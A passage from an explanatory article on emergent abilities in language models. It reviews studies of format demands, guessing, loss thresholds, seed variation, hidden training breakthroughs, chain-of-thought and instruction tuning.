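| Digit matrices | Write the missing cell | Give the right cell a higher probability than seven wrong ones |
| Reflection problems | Write the answer | Give the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one |
| LAMBADA | Predict the last word after a question that asks for it | Predict the last word straight after the passage |
| Grammaticality | Answer "1" or "2" when asked which sentence is more correct | Give the grammatical sentence the higher probability |

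For "choosing" in the first two tests, the researchers use the completion format, so the model never sees the options.

### How the gap changed with size and training

Hu and Frank tested 13 base models from five families:

| Family | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion | 207 billion |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 3 and 2.5 trillion |
| Gemma | 2 and 7 billion | 2 and 6 trillion |
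| Llama 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 2 trillion |
| Mistral | 7 billion | Unknown |

They also tested 10 checkpoints of OLMo 7B on the digit matrices and on LAMBADA.

The demand gap is the difference between two log-probabilities of the last word for LAMBADA, and a difference in log odds for the other tests. The log odds of an accuracy p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90% and −4.6 at 1%.

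To find out whether the gap depends on size, Hu and Frank fitted a regression that predicts each result from the model's size, the response method and the interaction between the two. The interaction measures how much more an increase in size helps under one method than under the other. They did the same with training steps in place of size:

| Test | Interaction with model size | Interaction with training steps |
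|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 | z = 2.64, p = 0.008 |
| Reflection problems | Not significant | Not tested |
| LAMBADA | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 | t = 24.41, p < 0.0001 |
| Grammaticality | z = 2.00, p = 0.046 | Not tested |

A z or t value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and researchers conventionally count a z beyond 1.96 as significant. On three of the four tests, the gap was smaller for larger models, as Hu and Frank had predicted. The grammaticality result is only just significant by this convention.

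On LAMBADA, a p-value of 0.005 is large for a t of 7.65. It fits a test with only about three degrees of freedom, which would mean that the regression treats the five model families, rather than the many passages, as independent observations. That is the cautious approach, but it leaves a small sample. Mistral has only one size, so it can't show a change with size, and OLMo and Gemma have two each.

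Pythia, the family with the most sizes, was an exception. Its gap stayed roughly flat as the models grew, both in the two tests that compare writing with choosing and on grammaticality. OLMo's gap on grammaticality was also fairly flat. Neither family did appreciably better than chance at any size when asked which sentence was more correct. So within families, only Gemma and Llama 2 can account for the shrinking gap on grammaticality. Hu and Frank suggest that Pythia differs because it trained on about a tenth as much text as the others. They also suggest that its gap might begin to shrink at larger sizes, which is hard to test because the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters.

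In the OLMo checkpoints, the easier response format gave better results earlier in training. On LAMBADA, the log-probability of the last word soon reached a high plateau when the word came directly after the passage, but kept rising when it came after the question, much as OLMo's letter score on MMLU rose later than its completion score. Hu and Frank fitted trend lines and did not look for thresholds, so their results are evidence of when an ability becomes visible but provide little evidence of how abruptly it does so.

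### What a model that knows nothing would score

Writing an answer and choosing one also differ in their chance levels. A model with no ability on the task, hidden or otherwise, could score 50% by choosing between two options and 1% by writing the answer, a gap of 4.6 in log odds.

The gap would also shrink as such models improved. Suppose that the models in an invented family know the answer to a share k of the questions, always write it correctly when they know it, and otherwise guess. With g as the chance of a lucky choice, a model gets k right by writing and k + (1 − k)g by choosing:

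| Answers known and written (k) | Choosing between 2 | Gap in log odds | Choosing among 8 | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 4.6 | 13% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 60% | 1.8 | 30% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 75% | 1.1 | 56% | 0.3 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.7 | 91% | 0.1 |

These models have no trouble with the harder format, yet the gap between their scores in the two formats shrinks steadily as they improve. Hu and Frank call this pattern the signature of task demands. Measuring the gap in percentage points would not help, because that gap, (1 − k)g, also shrinks.

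The formula (score − g) / (1 − g) corrects for guessing, where g is the accuracy expected from random guessing. A model that chooses correctly among eight options 30% of the time gets a corrected score of 20%. If it also gets 20% right when it has to write the answers, there's no sign of hidden ability, but there is if it gets only 5% right. Hu and Frank computed their log-odds gaps from uncorrected accuracies, so guessing may have inflated the gaps they found for the digit matrices and the reflection problems.

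Guessing does not explain the gap on LAMBADA, because both methods measure the probability of the same word, and a model that understood the question perfectly would give that word the same probability each time. Guessing also does not explain the gap on the grammaticality test, because both methods involve a choice between two sentences, and a model with no knowledge of grammar would score 50% under both. The higher scores that models got from their probabilities therefore reflect something they had learned.

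### Digit matrices and reflection problems

For the digit matrices, the rate of improvement during training gives some evidence against the guessing explanation. If guessing were the only difference between the formats, accuracy at choosing among eight options would rise only seven-eighths as fast as accuracy at writing the answer, as it does in the invented family. Hu and Frank found that choosing improved faster than writing early in training in the OLMo checkpoints.

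But the writing format isn't necessarily hiding the extra ability. It demands little here, because the model continues a grid after an opening bracket and the researchers cut its output off at the closing one, so it doesn't have to learn to stop. Hu and Frank explain that a correct answer can be more probable than the other options and still be too improbable for the model to write. For the grid above, a model might have worked out that the middle digit is 2 and have no idea about the other two. That can be enough to beat most of the wrong options, but not to write the cell. Choosing then gives a kind of partial credit, and the gap between the two methods is more like the gap between a graded score and exact match than a problem of format.

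The chance of writing a correct answer by luck also varies between items. Webb and colleagues put it close to zero because there are so many possible responses. That is true of cells with three digits, but some of the easier grids have one digit per cell and follow one rule, such as the same three digits in every row. The missing digit then appears in two of the eight visible cells, so a model that copied a visible cell at random would be right a quarter of the time, twice as often as one that guessed among the eight options.

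The reflection problems provide the weakest evidence of hidden ability. Chance accuracy in the easier format is 50%, and the score measures only whether a model prefers the right answer to the tempting one. Hu and Frank found that the small models slightly preferred the right answer but much preferred to write something else. They left Pythia 1B out of the plot because its gap was infinite, which happens when one of the accuracies is exactly 0% or 100%. Most likely, the model wrote no correct answers.

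A model can slightly prefer the right answer without any reasoning. One of the three kinds of problem asks how long 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets if 7 people need 7 hours to tailor 7. The right answer is 7 hours, and the tempting one is 4. In Hagendorff and colleagues' own experiments, two small GPT-3 models each got 15% of all the problems right, and all but one of the correct answers were to problems of this kind. The models tended to repeat whichever number occurred most often in the question. A model that did this and guessed on the other two kinds would prefer the right answer 67% of the time. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that the argument from task demands also applies to high scores, which don't establish competence if a shallow shortcut can produce them.

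Larger models did worse on the easier version. In Hu and Frank's study, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiments, the largest GPT-3 models wrote it 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 55% for people. A model has to follow the question fairly well to favor the tempting answer. The gap between choosing and writing scores on this test can therefore shrink because the choosing score drops, even if the writing score does not improve.

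### One wording for each question

LAMBADA and the grammaticality test avoid the guessing problem, but Hu and Frank used only one wording of the question for each. They refer readers to Hu and Levy's experiments with three wordings in English and a smaller experiment in Chinese, where the results were similar. However, those experiments used other models, most of which had instruction tuning or similar further training, while Hu and Frank's were all base models.

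The wording could matter a good deal. On the grammaticality test, the model has to answer "1" or "2", so it must connect a label with a sentence, as it must connect a letter with an option on MMLU. Hu and Frank ran each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "1" would score exactly 50%. They ran their experiments in March 2024, before OLMo-7B-0424 was released, so they used the earlier OLMo 7B, which was poor at answering with letters. Its failure on the grammar question may have had nothing to do with understanding the words "grammatically correct". Asking for a "yes" or "no" about one sentence at a time would remove the labels, though Hu and Levy's results suggest that judging single sentences has drawbacks of its own.

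On LAMBADA, the question ends with the word "Prediction:", and the score is the probability that the target word comes directly after it. A model inclined to write "Coffee" with a capital letter, or to repeat the whole last sentence first, would score poorly even if it had identified the word. This is still a format problem, but a narrower one than failing to understand what the question asks.

Hu and Levy's exceptions also complicate the prediction that the weakest models lose the most from a harder format. On last-word prediction, their smallest model, the 80-million-parameter Flan-T5, did best when given an instruction. Flan-T5 had been instruction-tuned, which is one way to lower a format's demands, so its result doesn't contradict findings about base models, but it does mean that size alone doesn't determine the gap between formats.

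Several of the datasets were public before the models were trained, so some models may have seen the test items. Hu and Frank think this matters little, because they compare two scores from the same model and see no strong reason why earlier exposure would favour one method. If a model had memorised a LAMBADA passage, it would probably continue the passage more easily than it would answer a question about it. Since larger models tend to memorise more, the gap between the two scores would then widen with model size, but Hu and Frank found the opposite.

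### When writing is easier than choosing

West, Lu and colleagues (2023) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *The Generative AI Paradox*. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks from 13 datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. Each task had one version where the model writes a response and another where it picks one. Crowd workers judged whether each written response was acceptable. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse than people at choosing. Both models did so on 7.

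West and colleagues' claim is about models relative to people, whereas Hu and Frank compare two scores from one model. Hu and Frank still treat it as a contrary result and suggest that the wrong options were unusually hard to reject. West and colleagues did write hard wrong options, which lowered GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right summary on one dataset, XSUM, from 100% to 19%. But they wrote them for only two of the 13 datasets, so these options can't explain the whole pattern, although some of the other datasets, such as HellaSwag, come with wrong options chosen to fool models.

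The XSUM result also has an alternative explanation, which is that GPT-4 may have been biased toward its own writing. GPT-4 wrote the hard wrong summaries from documents in which the researchers had swapped some of the names, while people wrote the correct ones.

The number of acceptable answers probably matters more. A document has many good summaries, and a crowd worker can accept any of them, but a digit matrix has one right answer. In a further experiment, West and colleagues gave GPT-4 precise constraints, such as writing a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft", seventh is "beach" and tenth is "math". The model was often better at judging whether its text met the constraints than at writing text that did. Writing can therefore be harder or easier than judging, even for a single model.

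Writing out the steps can also help a model find the answer. When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the reflection problems, one of the largest GPT-3 models went from solving 5% of them to solving 28%. A comparison of finished answers, much like the forced format that Ray tested, doesn't let a model write out its steps.

Hu and Frank's argument depends on a model having one underlying ability, which each response format reveals to a different degree. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* challenges this by finding that a model's knowledge is intertwined in its parameters with the way someone asks for it. If so, a good completion score doesn't guarantee that the model has the same knowledge available when it scores poorly on written answers, and it may have to learn some of that knowledge again for each format. This would also affect attempts to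 remove dangerous knowledge, since deleting it in one format may leave it available in another.

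## Jumps that remain under continuous scores

If pass/fail scoring caused every jump, a continuous score would turn each one into a gradual climb. Du and colleagues tested this on two sets of exam questions and found that, even with continuous scores, the curves stayed flat at chance and then turned upward. They also plotted performance against a measure of how well a model predicts text instead of against its size.

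### Ability plotted against pre-training loss

Parameter count is a poor guide to how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on a lot of text can learn more than a large one trained on little. Du and colleagues therefore plotted test results against pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the training text.

They trained three main models, two with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each and one with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gives roughly 70 points for each of the first two models and almost 60 for the largest, without the gaps in the 2022 curves. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same basic design, tokenizer and mix of training text, which was four parts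 English to one part Chinese.

The researchers used six English tests and a Chinese counterpart for each. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size. The three main models followed separate curves on most tests when their scores were plotted against training computation, so loss predicted scores better than computation did.

On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. A loss of 2.2 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 11%. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on the four tests. The main model with 1.5 billion parameters did, after enough training,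 though the MMLU threshold in the 2022 list is 70 billion parameters or more.

Du and colleagues then rescored the checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous scores, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both trends changed at the same loss as the trend in accuracy. The Brier score had been falling before that point, but they do not count this as progress because the score stayed at or above 0.75. Random guessing among four options gets 0.75 when the squared differences are summed over the options.

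The curve bends at a loss of 2.2, and the scores climb gradually once the loss passes that threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues found two properties in the idea of emergence, sharpness and unpredictability, and this result mainly supports unpredictability. Wei also defends emergence as unpredictable in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He grants that a curve might look smooth if it included enough model sizes, but argues that extrapolating its flat part would still give no hint of the rise. He writes that researchers predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, while other behaviours are unpredictable even from models trained with half.

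### A definition in terms of loss

From these results Du and colleagues derive a new definition. An ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With performance rescaled so that random guessing scores 0, they write it as

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. To get back to model size, they use a scaling law for a fixed amount of training text:

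L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. The ability then appears at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Suppose that N₀ is 1 billion, α is 0.25 and L∞ is 1.7. The ability then appears at 16 billion parameters if the loss threshold is 2.2, and at 39 billion if it is 2.1. A small error in the threshold can therefore cause a large error in the predicted model size.

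Taken literally, the definition covers anything that a badly trained model cannot do, including the eight abilities that improved smoothly. The formula is stricter because it requires performance to stay at chance while the loss is above the threshold. The figure of 2.2 is meaningful only for this set of models. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, the loss depends on the training text and on how a model splits text into tokens, so losses can't be compared between models that differ in either.

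Loss also predicted scores in two other model families, Meta's LLaMA and the open Pythia models, but the threshold could not be confirmed in either, because Meta had published no intermediate checkpoints of LLaMA and even the largest Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K.

### Written answers and the flat part of the curve

The word problems matter because they are not multiple choice. The model reads some solved examples, writes out its reasoning and gives a number. But Du and colleagues scored these answers only by exact match, so the finding that the bend remains under a continuous score applies only to MMLU and C-Eval.

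Their statistics contain a hint that exact match hid some early progress on the word problems. They report the rank correlation between loss and score, which is −1 if every fall in the loss comes with a rise in the score:

| Test | Type of answer | Reported curve | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | Multiple choice | Rises from the start | −0.977 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice | Flat, then rises | −0.804 |
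| C-Eval | Multiple choice | Flat, then rises | −0.831 |
| GSM8K | Written | Flat, then rises | −0.975 |
| GSM8K, Chinese | Written | Flat, then rises | −0.948 |

Random variation along a flat stretch weakens a rank correlation, which seems to have happened on MMLU and C-Eval. For the same checkpoints, the correlation was almost perfect on GSM8K, about as strong as on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. The most likely reason is that scores on GSM8K's word problems were already rising slowly before the loss reached 2.2, but were too low for the rise to be noticeable on a plot. Scores would follow such a curve if each problem required several correct steps and the accuracy of each step rose steadily.

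Du and colleagues also tested the three main models on three BIG-bench tasks with published jumps, and saw turning points there too.

### Letters or answer texts

The continuous scores on MMLU and C-Eval are weaker evidence than they seem if they were computed from the probabilities of the letters A to D, since a model that cannot yet use letters to answer gives each a probability near 0.25 however much it knows. Du and colleagues do not state whether they compared letters or answer texts, but their argument about the Brier score suggests letters. They describe a model that gives A, B, C and D the same four probabilities on every question, which is natural for letters but odd for answer texts, which change with each question.

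The timing also fits the idea that models learn the letter format late. Among the 28 models, those that stayed at chance had all seen 500 billion tokens or fewer, and OLMo-7B-0424 began to use letters after about 400 billion. However, OLMo had a different design and different training text, so this agreement may be a coincidence.

RACE is the best evidence against the format explanation. Its questions are also multiple choice, and Du and colleagues used a similar prompt with solved examples, yet the scores rose from the start. They attribute the difference to difficulty, since a RACE question comes with an article that contains the answer, while MMLU asks for knowledge up to professional level. If the models could already choose between options on RACE, trouble with options would not explain the flat curve on MMLU. However, skill at answering with letters does not transfer perfectly between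 tasks, since OLMo-7B-0424 used letters well on science questions and badly on HellaSwag.

The word problems are a second difficulty for the format explanation, because their scores began to rise at about the same loss even though their answers aren't letters. A single cause would be simpler than two unrelated ones. But the shared value of 2.2 is an approximate reading from plots, and the rank correlations suggest that the word problems improved earlier than they appear to have.

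Rerunning MMLU in the completion format on the same checkpoints, with the same continuous scores, would separate the two explanations. The colour questions of Wiegreffe and colleagues, which put the answer in the question, would provide a further check:

| Measurement | If the models gain the knowledge at 2.2 | If they learn the letter format at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU by letter | Chance, then rises | Chance, then rises |
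| MMLU by completion | Chance, then rises | Above chance earlier, with no bend at 2.2 |
| Colour questions by letter | Near 100% before 2.2 | Chance, then near 100% |

Existing results point to an outcome between the two columns. Du and colleagues excluded the Pythia models because their MMLU scores stayed at chance, but Gu and colleagues found that scores in the completion format rose almost 7 points between two Pythia sizes. So the models' knowledge was already growing while their letter-format scores looked flat. The completion score might still rise more steeply near the threshold if the models learned the format and began gaining knowledge faster at about the same time.

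### Runs that differ only by chance

The strength of this argument depends on whether learning a format can produce a jump in a continuous score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a case where it does in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with random values, then continued training it on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time.

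When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs fell into two groups. One group scored close to 0% on MMLU because the models did not give their answers in the required form, and the other scored 25% or more. The loss on the answers, a continuous score, also had separate peaks, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). But the ordinary training loss of the 80 runs had one smooth peak, so the split did not arise because some runs trained better overall. With only 5% MMLU questions, most runs failed, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around or above chance. A larger version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level in every run on the 10% mixture. Models can therefore fall into two groups on a continuous score, depending on whether they have learned a format.

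Zhao and colleagues found the same split in other experiments, where format cannot explain it. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. To make this feasible, the models wrote the answer backwards, with markers for the digit positions. The researchers trained 200 copies at each size, differing only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, some copies could add the longer numbers and others got nearly all of them wrong. The failing copies had learned the answer format, since every copy learned the sums it trained on.

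Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the two groups. As a continuous alternative, they took the loss on the token in each correct answer to which the model gave the lowest probability, and averaged it over all test sums. The copies still fell into two groups at the sizes where their accuracy had split.

This bears on scaling curves because researchers usually train only one model per size. As the models grew, the most common result among the 200 copies jumped from failure to success between neighbouring sizes. But the share of copies that got more than 20% of the sums right mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those copies. An invented example has successful copies that score 80% and failed ones that score 0%:

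| Model size | Probability that a copy succeeds | Average score of many copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% |

The average score rises in equal steps with model size. But if a laboratory trains only one model at each size, 57% of the possible curves stay at zero and then jump once to 80%, and another 41% fall at least once as size increases. The jumps are real, since a given copy either can or cannot do the long sums, but the size at which a jump appears depends partly on luck.

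Zhao and colleagues trained several copies of a model at each size. Models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were. Successful copies appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer in the experiments on width. The researchers interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. The sizes at which most copies succeed are much larger, so someone who trained one model per size would probably put the threshold too high.

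In the grammar experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. For "The bird that can sing does eat", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb and gives "Does the bird that can sing eat?", while the wrong rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the bird that sing does eat?" On test sentences that distinguish the rules, a model that always uses the correct rule scores 100% and one that always uses the wrong rule scores 0%. Of 80 copies with six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, while copies with three layers clustered around 70%. The distribution of the loss across copies also had two peaks.

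All these models are tiny by current standards, or have damaged and retrained layers. Nobody can afford to train 200 copies of a frontier model to see whether its abilities vary in the same way. The tasks also go beyond the training examples, such as by requiring longer sums or a choice between two rules, and results on such tasks tend to vary more between runs than results on familiar material. But the experiments on long addition and grammar still provide good examples of jumps that neither the scoring nor the output format produces.

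### Abrupt changes behind a smooth loss

Sudden changes may also occur in skills that never show a jump on any test. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes within single training runs. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add two 3-digit numbers, and recorded the loss on 5,000 answer tokens every 20 training steps.

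Each token has its own loss curve, so one can group the tokens whose loss falls at the same times. Grouping recovered the positions in the answer, such as hundreds and thousands, which the model learned at different times. It did not recover carrying, since 51.4% of the tokens in the group with the highest share of carries involved one, roughly the share expected in random sums.

Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore split each token's loss further. Between two checkpoints, a model's parameters move in many directions at once, and the change in loss is approximately a sum over those directions b:

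change in loss ≈ Σ (slope of the loss along b × distance moved along b + a correction for curvature)

They chose up to 50 directions in which the loss surface curved most strongly, and added up the changes along each one over the whole run. Every token then had a separate curve for each direction, and the researchers grouped these curves instead:

| What they grouped | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
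|---|---|---|
| The loss itself | 51.4% | 0% |
| Changes in the loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Changes due to single parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Changes along the chosen directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

A hidden breakthrough is one that begins after step 1,000, by which point the average loss had levelled off. In a larger model, with 40 million parameters and trained on English Wikipedia, the method found groups with a common grammatical role. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

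The comparison somewhat favours the last method, which looks for groups along many directions and so has many more chances to find one full of carries than a single grouping of the loss does. The definition of a breakthrough is also generous, because it uses the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a gently bending curve has such a moment. The 35.5% is therefore a count of late changes, which are not necessarily sudden, although the plotted curves for carrying and for some grammatical groups do change sharply.

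The exact loss on the same tokens stays smooth through these changes, so a tester would not see them as jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth improvement can look like a jump under a harsh score. Conversely, if Kangaslahti and colleagues are right, many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth curve, so a smooth continuous score does not prove that the underlying skills grow smoothly.

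Some researchers doubt that curves can settle whether an ability is emergent. Berti and colleagues adopt a criterion from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who argue that emergence requires a compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. By this standard, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The tests are whether a simple mechanism tracks the ability, whether intervening on it changes the behaviour, and whether one can predict the behaviour from it without knowing the individual parameters. Berti and colleagues say that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list remain untested in this way. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not intervene on the directions they found. Wiegreffe and colleagues did intervene, by swapping internal states between runs, but the mechanism they located was for choosing a letter.

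### Words in a small Shakespeare model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) makes a weaker case for sudden change. Hong and Hong trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

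The average length of the correct words stayed near 1.5 characters and then rose to about 2.5 in an S-shaped curve. Several other statistics changed most sharply around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is a stage of training), while the loss on training and validation text did not change abruptly. The number of different incorrect words peaked at about the same time and then fell sharply.

Hong and Hong count a word as correct only if all its characters are right, which is exact match on a short answer, although they present their measures as continuous and as avoiding the problem of pass/fail scoring. If accuracy per character rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of producing a given three-letter word would rise from 12.5% to 73%.

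Hong and Hong's main statistic has a similar weakness. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and divided the variance of each count by its mean. During training, this ratio fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 towards 1 for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong interpret the reversal as a reorganisation of the model's vocabulary. But if each word is independently correct with probability p, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. When p rises from 10% to 80%, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. An increase in the share of correctly spelled words is therefore enough to produce the reversal, whether that increase is sudden or gradual.

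### Scores that fall before they rise

In his blog post, Wei cites plots from the GPT-4 report and a paper on U-shaped scaling that show performance getting worse over several model sizes and then rising sharply. He calls this a great example of emergence and doubts that another metric or way of plotting would make it look smooth or predictable.

He is probably right about the metric. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.5 at one size and 0.2 at the next, a continuous score records the decline too. But a dip can come from two skills that both grow steadily. A model might first learn a tempting rule that gives wrong answers and later the rule that gives right ones, much as the larger models in the reflection problems came to prefer the tempting answer. Let d be the probability that an invented model has learned the tempting rule and r the probability that it has learned the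 right one, which takes precedence. A model that has learned neither guesses between two options, so

score = r + (1 − r)(1 − d)/2

| Model size | Tempting rule (d) | Right rule (r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 28% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 46% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 81% |

Neither skill ever declines. A researcher who measured the two skills separately would see r begin to grow at size 2, but one who had only the scores of the first three models would expect the fourth to score even lower. The example shows that a dip does not require an abrupt change in the model, but it does not show that dips are easy to predict.

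Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation, which is variation between random seeds. In a counting task with 250 copies of each model size, average accuracy fell over part of the range as the models got wider, but the average among successful copies did not. The dip came from a temporary drop in the share of copies that succeeded. This explanation is the best reply to Wei for averages over many runs, but Zhao and colleagues did not test the tasks he cites. Published curves for large models usually have one run per size, and chance alone is unlikely to make several model families dip on the same task.

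### Reasoning step by step

Wei's other example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt show the reasoning as well as the answer, so that the model writes out its own steps. According to Wei's post, small models do worse with this method than when they answer directly, and large models do much better. He explains that small models cannot produce a long chain of reasoning, and their attempts to do so make their answers worse. The technique is therefore emergent, since an experiment on small models would suggest abandoning it.

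A change from harm to benefit looks like a change in kind, but two gradual curves can cross. Suppose that a problem takes five steps, and that a model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. Writing the steps out then succeeds with that probability to the fifth power, the same p^L formula as for answers of five tokens. Suppose also that direct answers improve slowly with size:

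| Model | Accuracy per step | Answer after written steps | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 3% | 8% |
| Medium | 0.70 | 17% | 15% |
| Large | 0.90 | 59% | 22% |
| Very large | 0.97 | 86% | 30% |

The technique hurts the small model, makes little difference to the medium one and triples or nearly triples the scores of the other two, with no sudden change in accuracy per step. The output format could exaggerate this shift from harm to benefit. A small model that loses track of its reasoning may never write the final line from which the scorer takes the answer, so it gets 0 even if some of its steps were right.

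This account is untested for the models Wei has in mind, and it is hard to test with a continuous score. A problem can have many valid chains of reasoning, so the probability a model assigns to one reference solution is weak evidence of whether it would find another. Grading each step would be more informative, but someone would have to decide what the steps are, which is the difficulty Barak raised about complex tasks.

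The size at which written reasoning begins to help also depends on training, so it applies only to particular models, as do the parameter counts on the 2022 list. If Ray is right that a forced format hurts models with fewer than 2 billion parameters because it leaves them no room to write out their reasoning, then by 2026 written reasoning was helping some models far smaller than those it first helped.

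## Teaching small models the format by examples and fine-tuning

If a small model fails a test only because it cannot produce the required format, teaching it the format should raise its score, and the jump in scores should appear at a smaller model size. If the model lacks the skill being tested, teaching it the format should not move the jump. Researchers can teach the format by putting solved examples in the prompt, or by briefly fine-tuning the model to follow instructions or to do the test task. All of these methods may also teach the skill, because solved examples contain correct answers as well as the format.

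### What solved examples in a prompt teach

Many of the curves behind the 2022 list come from few-shot prompts, so the small models had already seen examples of the format. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) studied what models learn from such prompts by corrupting the solved examples. They tested six models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but used only six of the datasets for the two largest models. Each prompt contained 16 solved examples.

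With correct examples, the models generally did much better than with none. The researchers then replaced every answer in the examples with a random one from the allowed set, so that an enthusiastic review might carry the label "negative". Nearly all the models lost only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The researchers also changed other parts of the examples:

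| Change to the solved examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Random answers from the allowed set | Falls by 0 to 5 points |
| Random sentences from elsewhere in place of the texts | Falls by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups |
| Random English words in place of the answers | Falls by a further 5 to 16 points, or by 0 to 2 |
| Texts without answers, or answers without texts | About the same as with no examples, or worse |

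The third row has two ranges because the researchers used two scoring methods. The larger falls occurred when they compared the probabilities of the answers given the text. The choice of words hardly mattered when they compared the probabilities of the text given each answer.

So the examples mainly showed the models what kind of text to expect, which answers were allowed, and that an answer follows each text. The models had learned how to connect a text to its right answer mostly in pre-training. Min and colleagues infer that prompting may not work on a task if the model has not already learned that connection.

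One exception is GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which scored nearly 14 points lower with random answers in its examples on a dataset of financial news phrases. Under one scoring method, several of the smaller models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct examples, so random answers could hardly lower their scores. The researchers therefore gave these models less weight.

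A few-shot prompt therefore mostly teaches the format. If a small model still scores at chance with such a prompt, it either lacks the skill or cannot pick up the format from a few examples, and these experiments can't distinguish the two. The researchers always took the most probable answer from the allowed set, so a model could not lose points by adding text after its answer or putting the answer in a sentence.

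### Instruction tuning and its falling threshold

Instruction tuning teaches a more general format, in which the model reads a request and responds as instructed. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) made an early instruction-tuned model, FLAN, from a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 public datasets into twelve types of task, wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and always tested FLAN on a type it had not trained on.

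Fine-tuning a model on some tasks and testing it on others helps separate learning the form of an answer from learning the skill being tested. Practice in translation and in judging the tone of reviews does not directly teach a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If its score on that task rises after such practice, the model has more likely learned how to respond to a request than how to make that judgment.

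The researchers repeated the training on models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models on the held-out tasks and made the three smaller ones worse. If small models failed mainly because they didn't know how to format their responses, they should have gained the most from this training. The researchers suggest that learning about 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a larger model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

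In their 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues counted this as an emergent ability because they also apply the term to techniques that have no effect or do harm until models reach a certain size. They put the threshold at 68 billion parameters, but the next smaller model had 8 billion, so the change from harm to benefit could have occurred anywhere between those sizes.

The threshold soon fell. Wei and colleagues report that Sanh and colleagues produced similar instruction-following in an 11-billion-parameter T5 model. T5 has one network that processes the input and another that generates the output, a design that typically does better after fine-tuning than FLAN's single network. Wei and colleagues also report that human raters judged OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which was trained on human feedback as well as examples, better than much larger models. That result is not directly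 comparable with FLAN's, because the raters judged InstructGPT's replies to a broad range of requests, while FLAN's scores measure performance on fixed tests.

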